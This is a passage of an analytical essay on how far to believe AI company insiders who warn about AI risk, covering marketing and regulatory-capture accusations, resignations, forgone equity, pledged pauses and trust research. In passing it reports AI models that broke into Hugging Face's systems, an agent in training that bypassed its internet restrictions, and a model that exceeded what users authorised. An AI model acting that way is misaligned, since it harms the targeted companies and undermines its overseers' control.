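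The model's weakness is that nobody knows the right numbers. Two people can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about how often an AI company would warn of a danger that didn't exist. When critics accuse company insiders, they are in effect arguing that this would happen very often.

### Warnings as advertising

One accusation is that warnings advertise the power of the product. It draws on "criti-hype", a term coined in 2021 by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines criti-hype as criticism that depends on and feeds the hype around the technology it attacks. Vinsel used the term for critics who accept a company's grand claims but treat them as bad news. Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as guest, extends the idea to companies that talk about doom while selling something.

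*To Be, Or Not To Be?* argues that many calls to regulate AI treat it as almost magical, although AI systems often fail to do what their makers promise. Its example is software marketed as able to read people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on fears that this software would manipulate emotions on a mass scale, until campaigners drew attention to the harm it was already doing.

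Calling a warning criti-hype is fair only if the technology is weaker than the warning claims. That was easier to argue in 2024 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Sceptics can still say that a break-in is far short of extinction, but they can no longer say that the danger is only hype.

Warnings about existential risk could benefit companies in other ways, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects several from the critical literature. Talk of catastrophe can attract investment and put executives at the centre of rule-making, with a message to regulators that amounts to "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". Academics and campaigners may also promote corporate interests without intending to.

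That last point extends the accusation to speakers such as Yoshua Bengio, but it gives little reason to disbelieve them. If OpenAI happens to profit from something Bengio says, the profit doesn't make him any more likely to say it when the danger is slight. Listeners should discount a warning because someone benefits from it only if that benefit helped prompt the warning.

Serazio runs into the same difficulty when he calls the warnings of Coxon and Amodei part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market listings worth a trillion dollars, which is certainly a motive. But an unintentional sales effect can't explain why an individual speaks, though it might explain which individuals get to speak. Investors may prefer founders who believe that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful, and these founders may hire people who agree.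 The people at the top would then all be sincere but still a biased sample of those who understand AI.

The usual reply to the charge that AI warnings are marketing is that fear drives customers away. In March 2026, several heads of AI companies privately told Axios reporters that they were nervous about a movement to ban AI taking off before the 2028 election (*AI CEOs are scaring America*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most advanced AI runs on, called the backlash "extremely hurtful" and blamed it on "doomers", according to Futurism. If warnings helped sell AI, one might expect Nvidia to welcome them.

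Companies' advertisements support the same conclusion. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency rather than human extinction.

But investors and large business customers may react differently from television viewers. Axios argues that portraying AI as immensely powerful suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps with fundraising even as it frightens consumers. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, but it's hard to credit the warnings for this, because the company's rapid growth gave investors a plainer reason to buy. Its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

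The accusation that warnings about AI risk are marketing is older than most of these companies' products. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records critics who thought Elon Musk talked about AI risk to increase sales. It notes in response that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the related accusation that he was raising the alarm to win the technical race. Like the early statements by Altman and Amodei, the donation is some evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that he was right.

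### Warnings as a way to shut out rivals

The other accusation is regulatory capture. Safety rules often impose costs that don't depend much on a company's size. Suppose a law required $10 million of testing for each new model. A company with billions in revenue would hardly notice, while a start-up might close. On this theory, a large company frightens legislators so that they will pass a law that drives out its competitors.

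David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, had shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Clark's description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

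Sacks answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

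Amodei gave a fuller answer a week later. The dispute partly concerned SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to support the bill. But the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

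The exemption is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic backed SB 53 to crush start-ups, since a law can't burden companies it doesn't cover. It doesn't show whether Anthropic hoped to gain on its large rivals. Amodei also argued, less convincingly, that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. But a company that wanted to capture the market would target the start-ups that build competing models, and most of those don't buy Claude.

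Nearly everyone in the quarrel had a stake. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, also attacked community insiders, describing an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to impose laws on the whole country. His complaint was about political power, so an exemption for small companies doesn't address it.

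The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosted. As Kahn recounts, Sacks repeated his claim that Anthropic was using fear for profit, to get rules that only it could easily meet. Baker, however, complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, increasing opposition to data centres and making business harder for AI companies.

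Both could be right if Anthropic cared more about its share of the market than about the market's size. In another invented example, a company with 30% of a $100 billion market would gain revenue if fear shrank the market to $80 billion and new rules raised its share to 60%. But this is a risky plan, since a frightened public might demand rules that hurt Anthropic most.

In reply, Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's hostility. He also wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies that spend less than a certain amount on training a model. A sceptic who can't inspect Amodei's motives can still check this claim by reading a bill to see which companies it would burden.

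### The same warning for and against interest

Listeners give a company's warning less or more weight depending on what they think the company wants. The table lists some of the motives that come up in the disputes above.

| What the listener thinks the company wants most | What the listener expects it to do about the danger | What an actual warning earns |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who will pay for the most powerful technology | Play it up | A discount |
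| Rules that small rivals can't afford to follow | Play it up | A discount |
| Consumers who feel safe using its products | Play it down | A bonus |
| Freedom from regulation | Play it down | A bonus |
| Local support for new data centres | Play it down | A bonus |

Two people both start at 10% and hear the same statement from Amodei. One thinks he is courting investors, uses the ratio of 1.5, and ends at 14%. The other thinks he is scaring off customers, uses the ratio of 10, and ends at 53%. Both reason correctly, but they disagree about whether the warning helps or hurts Anthropic, and hearing Amodei repeat it won't settle that disagreement.

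Evidence about the company might help test the capture theory. The theory would look more plausible if the company's executives warned legislators about extinction while assuring investors that everything was under control, and less plausible if they told both groups the same thing even though it hurt the company.

How much to discount a warning also depends on its content. A general statement that superintelligent AI could be dangerous does a company little harm and makes its research seem important. An admission that its own models have escaped and attacked another company is embarrassing and may lead to lawsuits. There is therefore less reason to discount OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion than its executives' general remarks about the future. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, so it would have been harder for OpenAI to keep quiet.

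### Industry speakers on other technologies

Research on food and the environment suggests that the public starts out suspicious of industry, and that industry's expertise doesn't overcome the suspicion. Frewer, Howard and colleagues (1996), in *What Determines Trust in Information About Food‐Related Risks?*, asked what people themselves mean by a trusted source. They interviewed 35 people, ran a second exercise with 35 people to collect the words they use to distinguish sources, and then tested the results in a survey of 888.

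Knowledge alone did not lead to trust; trusted sources combined several good qualities. Surprisingly, people most trusted sources with moderate accountability, rather than those with complete freedom. A company employee who needs permission to speak may have too little freedom to be believed, but if the result carries over to AI, a lone blogger who answers to nobody won't be the ideal messenger either.

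Hunt and Frewer (2001), in *Trust in sources of information about genetically modified food risks*, found that British people's trust in a source depended largely on how much they thought it knew and whether they thought it had a vested interest. They add that people can form these preconceptions from the source's name alone. A reader may therefore start discounting a warning on seeing the name "OpenAI", before reading the argument.

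Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), in *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication*, tied trust to the impressions that a speaker is knowledgeable, is open and honest, and cares. They also found that defying a negative stereotype was key to gaining trust. An AI company that admits its product is dangerous might gain trust this way, since people often suspect companies of hiding hazards. But the technology industry also has a reputation for exaggerating what it can do, and a warning about all-powerful AI confirms that stereotype for people who already believe it.

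These studies are imperfect guides to AI because food producers and polluters usually gain by calling their products safe. The public may distrust industry mainly when it offers reassurance. None of the three findings shows how people respond when a company warns them about its own product.

For an April 2026 experiment described in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) recruited 638 Chinese adults from an online panel and kept 635 after checking the quality of their answers. Each participant had to look for 40 seconds at a mock post from the social network Weibo about a risk of AI. Zhang randomly varied the source of the post (scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI) and whether it described a risk that Zhang classed as visible or invisible. Participants rated the credibility of the information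 and their fear of AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post.

A difference in credibility between companies and scientists would be a messenger effect. Zhang's published description of the data covers the design and measures but gives no results, and with about 106 people per source, the experiment could easily miss a small difference.

Results from China might not hold in America. Axios cites a 2025 Stanford report in which over 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans, so the two publics may start with different views of AI companies' motives. The experiment also used only posts that described a risk. To test whether a company gains credibility by speaking against its interest, a researcher would also have to show some participants a post in which the same company called AI safe.

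## Resignations, lost pay and warning about a technology while building it

People have less reason to suspect an AI researcher of warning for money once the researcher gives up the money. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, meaning an act that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean what they said. Michael Spence set out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He explained that employers can take a degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful, because able people find it easier than others to get one.

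A resignation works in a similar way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher would lose $1 million in shares by quitting but gain fame as a whistle-blower, which she values at $200,000. She would stay if she thought AI was harmless, because quitting would leave her $800,000 worse off, but she might accept that loss if she thought her work could help to kill everyone. The relevant figure is her net loss, after subtracting the value of any attention, speaking fees or new job that the resignation brings.

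### How far a resignation should move a listener

Most worried employees don't resign, but that doesn't weaken the evidence when one of them does. Suppose an employee would resign in protest with probability 0.05 if the danger were serious and 0.005 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a resignation raises a listener's belief that the danger is serious from 10% to about 53%, just as with the earlier probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03. Learning that the employee has stayed lowers it only to 9.6%.

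The ratio of 10 may be too high. A sincere person who is wrong gives up as much by quitting as one who is right, so the 0.005 has to include everyone who would quit over an imaginary danger. If alarm spreads easily among colleagues, the true figure might be 0.025. The ratio would then fall to 2, and the listener's probability would end at 18%.

Listeners also hear about whoever resigns, rather than following one employee chosen in advance. In a company of 1,000 people who decide independently, the original probabilities would produce about 50 resignations if the danger were serious and about 5 if it were not. Even if the danger is not serious, there is a 99% chance of at least one resignation, so knowing only that somebody has quit is almost no evidence of danger. The number of resignations is better evidence, but nobody knows how many to expect at a company building a harmless technology.

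### Three nuclear engineers and three AI researchers

In February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, three managers in General Electric's nuclear division in California, resigned together and said nuclear power was too dangerous. They gave up secure careers and testified to Congress later that month. The resignations made national news four months before Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have imposed strict safety conditions on nuclear plants.

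Defenders of the industry responded that all three engineers belonged to Creative Initiative, a spiritual movement whose members were campaigning for the measure. Voters rejected it by about two to one, though we can't tell from the vote whether they disbelieved the engineers or simply wanted the electricity. The three men later founded a consultancy that advised governments on nuclear safety, so they recovered some of what they had lost.

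Geoffrey Hinton gave up less when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75 and had sold his own company to Google ten years earlier. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. His pride probably suffered more than his finances, since he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work.

Journalists covered Hinton's warnings widely, but Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who runs the messaging service Signal, complained that he had not stood up for younger colleagues such as Timnit Gebru. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper critical of language models. Whittaker was comparing what Hinton had risked with what Gebru had.

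Daniel Kokotajlo faced a much clearer financial choice. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, the company wanted departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times put his shares at about $1.7 million, and he described them as at least 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, so he kept his. His refusal still shows sincerity, because when he refused he didn't know he would keep them.

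That June, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop such agreements, give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with regulators, and not punish people who go public after other routes fail. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees signed anonymously. Anonymity made signing less risky for them, so their signatures were weaker evidence of sincerity, but their fear of signing openly supported the letter's complaint.

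### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the views on his post with those on earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

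Coxon left Anthropic after four months, but employees had to stay for six to keep any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Other researchers had resigned over safety, but Mills presumes they had stayed long enough to keep their shares. The post already had more than 115 million views when Mills published this, so the lost shares can't explain why it spread.

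Some journalists treated the lost pay as proof of sincerity. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argued that warnings become harder to dismiss each time someone gives up real money to make one. Politicians took the post as an admission. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders said that the very people building AI admit it could threaten humanity's future, and he promised a bill to pause its development. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

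Coxon had written that his warning was not a marketing stunt, but Interia reported that some commentators were unconvinced, and Serazio still counted the warning as part of the sales pitch. President Trump called the alarm over AI a hoax by Democrats and likened it to global warming. The size of Coxon's audience doesn't show who was right because, as Lichtenberg explains, repetition can make a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true.

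Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long sought to build human-level AI, grants in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". But he argues that Coxon was an effective altruist before he worked on large language models, and that the resignation was part of an organised media campaign. Goertzel's evidence for a campaign is thin: a past fellowship, a reported scholarship and the convenient timing. His claim about Coxon's earlier beliefs matters more, because if Coxon already held them when he joined OpenAI, his resignation and lost shares show that he meant them but not that he saw something inside the companies that convinced him.

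Coxon's account supports this narrower reading. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His contribution as an insider was to report what his colleagues privately believe.

Several people who still worked at Anthropic confirmed that report. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It is hard to see how Anthropic gains when a senior employee says it has no plan, whereas a remark about AI's terrifying power might help to sell the technology. Hubinger's statement may be better evidence than Coxon's resignation,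 even though Hubinger kept his salary.

### The shares that Coxon kept

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. On 9 November he appeared at Stanford University with the political scientist Robert Reich, who asked whether the shares undermined his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes his reply: "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." Coxon agreed that giving up the shares would help his case but said he would do it only if it would change something.

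People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic went public, and his sacrifice there began to look larger than it had in September. Boursorama's *Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) noted that most of his former colleagues had become multimillionaires.

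Coxon's OpenAI shares don't obviously count against him. He wants politicians to slow AI companies down, which would probably make OpenAI worth less, so while he held the shares he was probably arguing against his own interest. They would give him a reason to exaggerate only if warnings raise OpenAI's value, as proponents of the marketing theory assume. People seem to have mocked him instead for calling the money tainted while keeping it. Giving it to AI safety organisations ends that contradiction, but it won't reassure Goertzel, who thinks those organisations are part of the problem.

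Sam Altman's experience also suggests that giving up money doesn't reliably earn trust. He turned down a stake in OpenAI in its early days. His co-founder Greg Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that Altman now regrets the decision and has called it a "big trust-destroying thing". Perhaps people suspect a hidden motive when they can't find an ordinary one. Altman was also rich from other investments, which made the sacrifice easier to dismiss.

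Resignations weaken one version of the marketing charge, that companies plan their employees' warnings. Robert O'Callahan left Google in the autumn of 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports his departure in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* and argues that if companies wanted such warnings as advertisements, they would not discourage staff from giving them, and the most worried employees would not have to resign in order to talk. The discouragement can't be total, since more than a thousand employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, but a company that had planned its employees' warnings would be unlikely to penalize them for speaking.

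### Whether the sacrifice or the argument persuades

Experiments suggest that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest, even if they are criminals. In Walster, Aronson and Abrahams's *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), students read a newspaper interview with either an invented criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, or a respected public official. The speaker argued that the courts should have either more power or less. When Napolitano argued for weaker courts, students' opinions moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the official.

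Three in four Americans have little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, so these executives start with credibility closer to Napolitano's than to the official's. The experiment gives them some hope, but Napolitano would lose his advantage if readers suspected that he profited from longer sentences. Everyone knows that criminals don't want longer sentences, while people disagree about whether warnings help or hurt an AI company.

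He also gave nothing up, so the study doesn't test whether a sacrifice persuades. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019). They used a speech by Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who once tore up genetically modified crops and publicly apologised for it in 2013. Some participants watched a clip of him only describing the benefits of the crops. Others watched clips in which he also explained how he had changed his mind.

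The conversion story improved attitudes to the crops more than the plain case did. Lyons and colleagues considered two explanations. Lynas might have seemed more credible because he risked friends and reputation by turning on his own movement. Or his argument might have seemed stronger because he had once held the opposite view, so he knew the objections and could say what overcame them. The results favoured the second explanation. Viewers of the conversion clips rated his argument as stronger, and the change in attitude was more closely associated with this rating than with his credibility.

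That analysis provides weaker evidence than the experiment's main result. The experiment randomized which clip people watched but not how they rated the argument, and people who came to agree with Lynas may have rated his argument highly for that reason. Viewers also had to infer what he had lost by changing his position.

If the finding holds for AI, explaining what changed the speaker's mind will add more to a warning's credibility than the size of the lost pay. Hinton could explain his change of mind because he had thought human-level AI was decades away and then revised his estimate. Coxon's post mostly reported what other people believed. An experimenter could test the effect of lost pay directly by showing all participants Coxon's post and telling only half of them about the shares.

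### Advice that the speaker doesn't follow

Most company insiders who warn about AI stay in their jobs and keep building it, much as some climate scientists keep flying. Attari, Krantz and Weber studied the climate case in *Statements about Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (2016). In two large online surveys, participants read about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. The descriptions differed in how much energy the researcher personally used.

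Participants found researchers with a large carbon footprint much less credible than those with a small one, and were less willing to follow their advice. The effect was large even among participants who thought climate change was important, so the footprint wasn't just an excuse for people who already rejected the message.

In *Climate Change Communicators' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Audience's Policy Support* (2019), the same three researchers found that a speaker's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies they recommended, so the effect isn't limited to personal advice. Speakers who had since cut their energy use regained much of the lost credibility.

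Listeners may judge what a speaker believes by how the speaker behaves. They may reason that someone who really thought flying was a disaster would fly less, and that someone who really thought AI might kill everyone would stop building it. Logically, though, a speaker's own carbon footprint should hardly matter. A person can favour higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money, because one person's payment changes little compared with a law that applies to everybody.

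*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) gives a different account of what annoys people about hypocrisy. The study found that when someone condemns a bad act, listeners infer that the person doesn't do it. Condemning the act conveyed this more convincingly than saying "I don't do it". A hypocrite therefore gains an undeserved reputation, and participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their own behaviour.

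In a further study, participants did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted to doing the thing they condemned. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help.

The two lines of research imply different reactions to the head of an AI company who warns about AI. Dario Amodei builds AI openly, so Jordan and colleagues' results suggest that people won't despise him for it. The climate studies suggest that they will still doubt his warnings. These findings are compatible because one research team measured moral judgements of a person and the other measured belief in a message. For example, a man who smokes while telling his children not to may seem honest to them but still fail to convince them that smoking can kill them.

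### Amodei's essay

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He also made the kind of admissions that Jordan and colleagues' results favour. He wrote that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he also disclosed that Anthropic had seen incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less serious, and blamed them partly on flaws in the company's own training.

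The essay proposes three steps. First, Anthropic would give independent evaluators desks, passes and computers in its offices, and the right to publish their findings, which the company could not censor merely because they were unfavourable. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, which would require an exemption from American competition law. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments.

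Infobae noted that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was letting evaluators monitor it, while slowing down depended on others. A damaging report might frighten customers and investors, so a company with much to hide would be less likely to invite evaluators in. That promise is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the rest of the essay, which commits Anthropic to nothing unless its rivals agree.

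Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that readers' opinions ranged from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public) to a complaint that pacing was nowhere near enough. Altman had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026), but he now agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too.

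Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A leader may benefit from a slower race if the rules keep every company in its current position. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also rejected Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to banking supervisors, who have influence because governments can punish banks.

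The share sale went ahead on 19 November and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The seven founders had already promised 80% of their shares to charity, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), which put the value at more than $100 billion. A founder who gives away most of his shares has less to gain from hype. But the founders would still have billions, and the promise doesn't reduce Anthropic's need to satisfy its new shareholders.

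Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf on enforcement. He proposed principles for legislation in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The principles covered evaluators inside companies and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. A law of this kind would bind Anthropic even if its leaders changed their minds.

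### A withdrawn pledge and several pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for developing more dangerous models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

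The old promise was a costly signal, but Anthropic would bear the cost only if it had to pause. A pause could have cost it billions, so a company that thought the danger imaginary had little reason to risk one. When that cost came closer, Anthropic rewrote the promise. It did so openly, so people should not dislike it as they do secret hypocrites, but they lost a reason to believe its next promise. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic defended itself partly by citing the same policy, which City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described as setting out when to slow development.

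Companies stopped some work during 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions.

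These pauses were expensive because idle computers still cost money, and rivals kept working in the meantime. But a company whose product has just broken into another company's systems has ordinary reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and angry regulators. By the discounting principle, those reasons make a pause weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction. The first pauses were also short. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August.

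OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by outside pressure. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within what its users authorised. Outsiders had not seen the internal tests, so OpenAI could have released the model anyway. Even so, customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions, so a company indifferent to extinction might also have held it back.

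Altman also ruled out a share sale by OpenAI in 2026, giving concerns about AI safety as the main reason. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credited Coxon's post with influencing the delay, but acknowledged that OpenAI might have planned it anyway. If so, OpenAI gave up nothing by announcing it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, raises a similar doubt about slowing down in general and suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch. If companies would save money by slowing down, their willingness to do so is weaker evidence of what they fear.

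### Why the companies stay

When critics say Anthropic should stop building AI, its leaders reply that they expect other companies to build powerful AI anyway, so quitting would hand the lead to people who take less care. They also say that staying lets them study the most advanced models and influence the rules. Hinton gave the New York Times a humbler version of this argument, saying he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

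By this argument, a company can want everyone to slow down and refuse to slow down alone without contradicting itself. The argument depends on two predictions, that rivals would take its place and that they would behave worse. Neither is absurd, given how close OpenAI is to Anthropic.

Critics reply that every company in the race can say the same, and that each new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. He also said no company had the right to make this choice for everyone, calling it "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

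In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about an essay Amodei published in January 2026. Amodei wrote that others would go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz thinks that by treating the race as settled, Amodei ruled out the expensive measures that his own account of the danger seemed to require. The September essay partly addresses this by calling for those measures, but only if rivals join in.

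The companies' reason is almost no evidence of sincerity, because a cynical company would give it too. Their behaviour would be more informative if the excuse disappeared. If OpenAI and Google agreed to a training limit that inspectors could check, a company that meant what it said would sign too, while one that had used its rivals as an excuse would find a new objection. Coxon expects new objections. He said at Stanford that the companies give only "lip service" to slowing down, to keep their employees from leaving.

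Yet he isn't sure that the employees should leave. In the same conversation, NDTV reports, Coxon said that he might have more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back.

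## Shared values, group ties and messengers from outside the AI safety community

Giving up money can show that a speaker is sincere without showing what the speaker wants. A churchgoing nurse in Ohio may accept that Jacob Coxon, a former rationalist from London, means every word and still doubt that he wants the same future as she does. Psychologists call a listener's impression that the speaker wants the same things "value similarity". According to one influential theory, it is the main source of trust in people connected with a risky technology.

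### Trusting people who seem to want the same things

In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) proposed that people trust those who share their "salient" values, the ones that seem to matter for the question at hand. A farmer and an environmentalist may both love their families, but in an argument about pesticides they will care more about whether the other puts cheap food or clean rivers first.

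Researchers surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. According to their model, shared values lead people to trust those responsible for a technology, and that trust leads them to see more benefits and fewer risks. The model fitted the students' answers very well. People who see large benefits in a technology usually see small risks. This link weakened once the researchers controlled for trust, so trust may influence both judgements.

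In that study, trust made people less afraid because they trusted the people behind the technology, whereas trust in someone who warns should make people more afraid. *Trust and the communication of flood risks* found both patterns in one survey. Residents who trusted their local government saw less risk of flooding in their municipality, while those who trusted emergency volunteers saw slightly more. By analogy, someone who trusts Sam Altman to manage AI may fear it less, and someone who trusts Yoshua Bengio may fear it more.

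Surveys can't easily show whether trust changes anyone's mind. *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2006) compares three accounts of trust. People may add up a speaker's separate qualities, such as competence and care. They may look for shared values. Or they may trust whoever agrees with the attitude they already hold, in which case a trusted speaker only tells them what they already think. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021), a review of the field, notes that most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause, and that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked.

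Researchers have also questioned whether people rely on trust because they can't check the facts. In another study from 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich surveyed 90 students and found that trust in the authorities was related to perceived risk only when the students felt they knew little about the hazard. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards and found instead that trust mattered slightly more to people who felt well informed.

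Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered a little more to people who felt they had too little control over a hazard, though they had not planned this analysis in detail and AI was not among the hazards they studied. If the pattern holds for AI, people may look for a speaker to trust more because they feel helpless than because the subject is technical.

Speakers who announce their values to gain trust can lose it instead. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) showed 494 Americans a slide from a talk by an invented scientist, Dr Riley Spence, on whether BPA, a chemical in plastics, harms people. On some slides Spence said he put public health or economic growth first, and on others he mentioned no values. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how competent, honest and trustworthy he seemed.

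Spence lost 0.75 points on average when he said he valued growth and 0.31 when he said he valued public health. Even among participants who put public health first themselves, he scored 0.63 points lower when he said he shared that priority and found BPA harmful than when he reported the same finding without mentioning values. The same group hardly marked him down when he said he valued public health but found BPA harmless. Perhaps people suspect that a speaker whose conclusion fits his declared values reached it in advance. The groups were small, and Elliott and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

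Another result of the experiment is encouraging for people who warn. Spence scored about a point higher when he concluded that BPA was harmful than when he concluded that it wasn't, and no statement of values changed his score by that much.

### Respect without warmth

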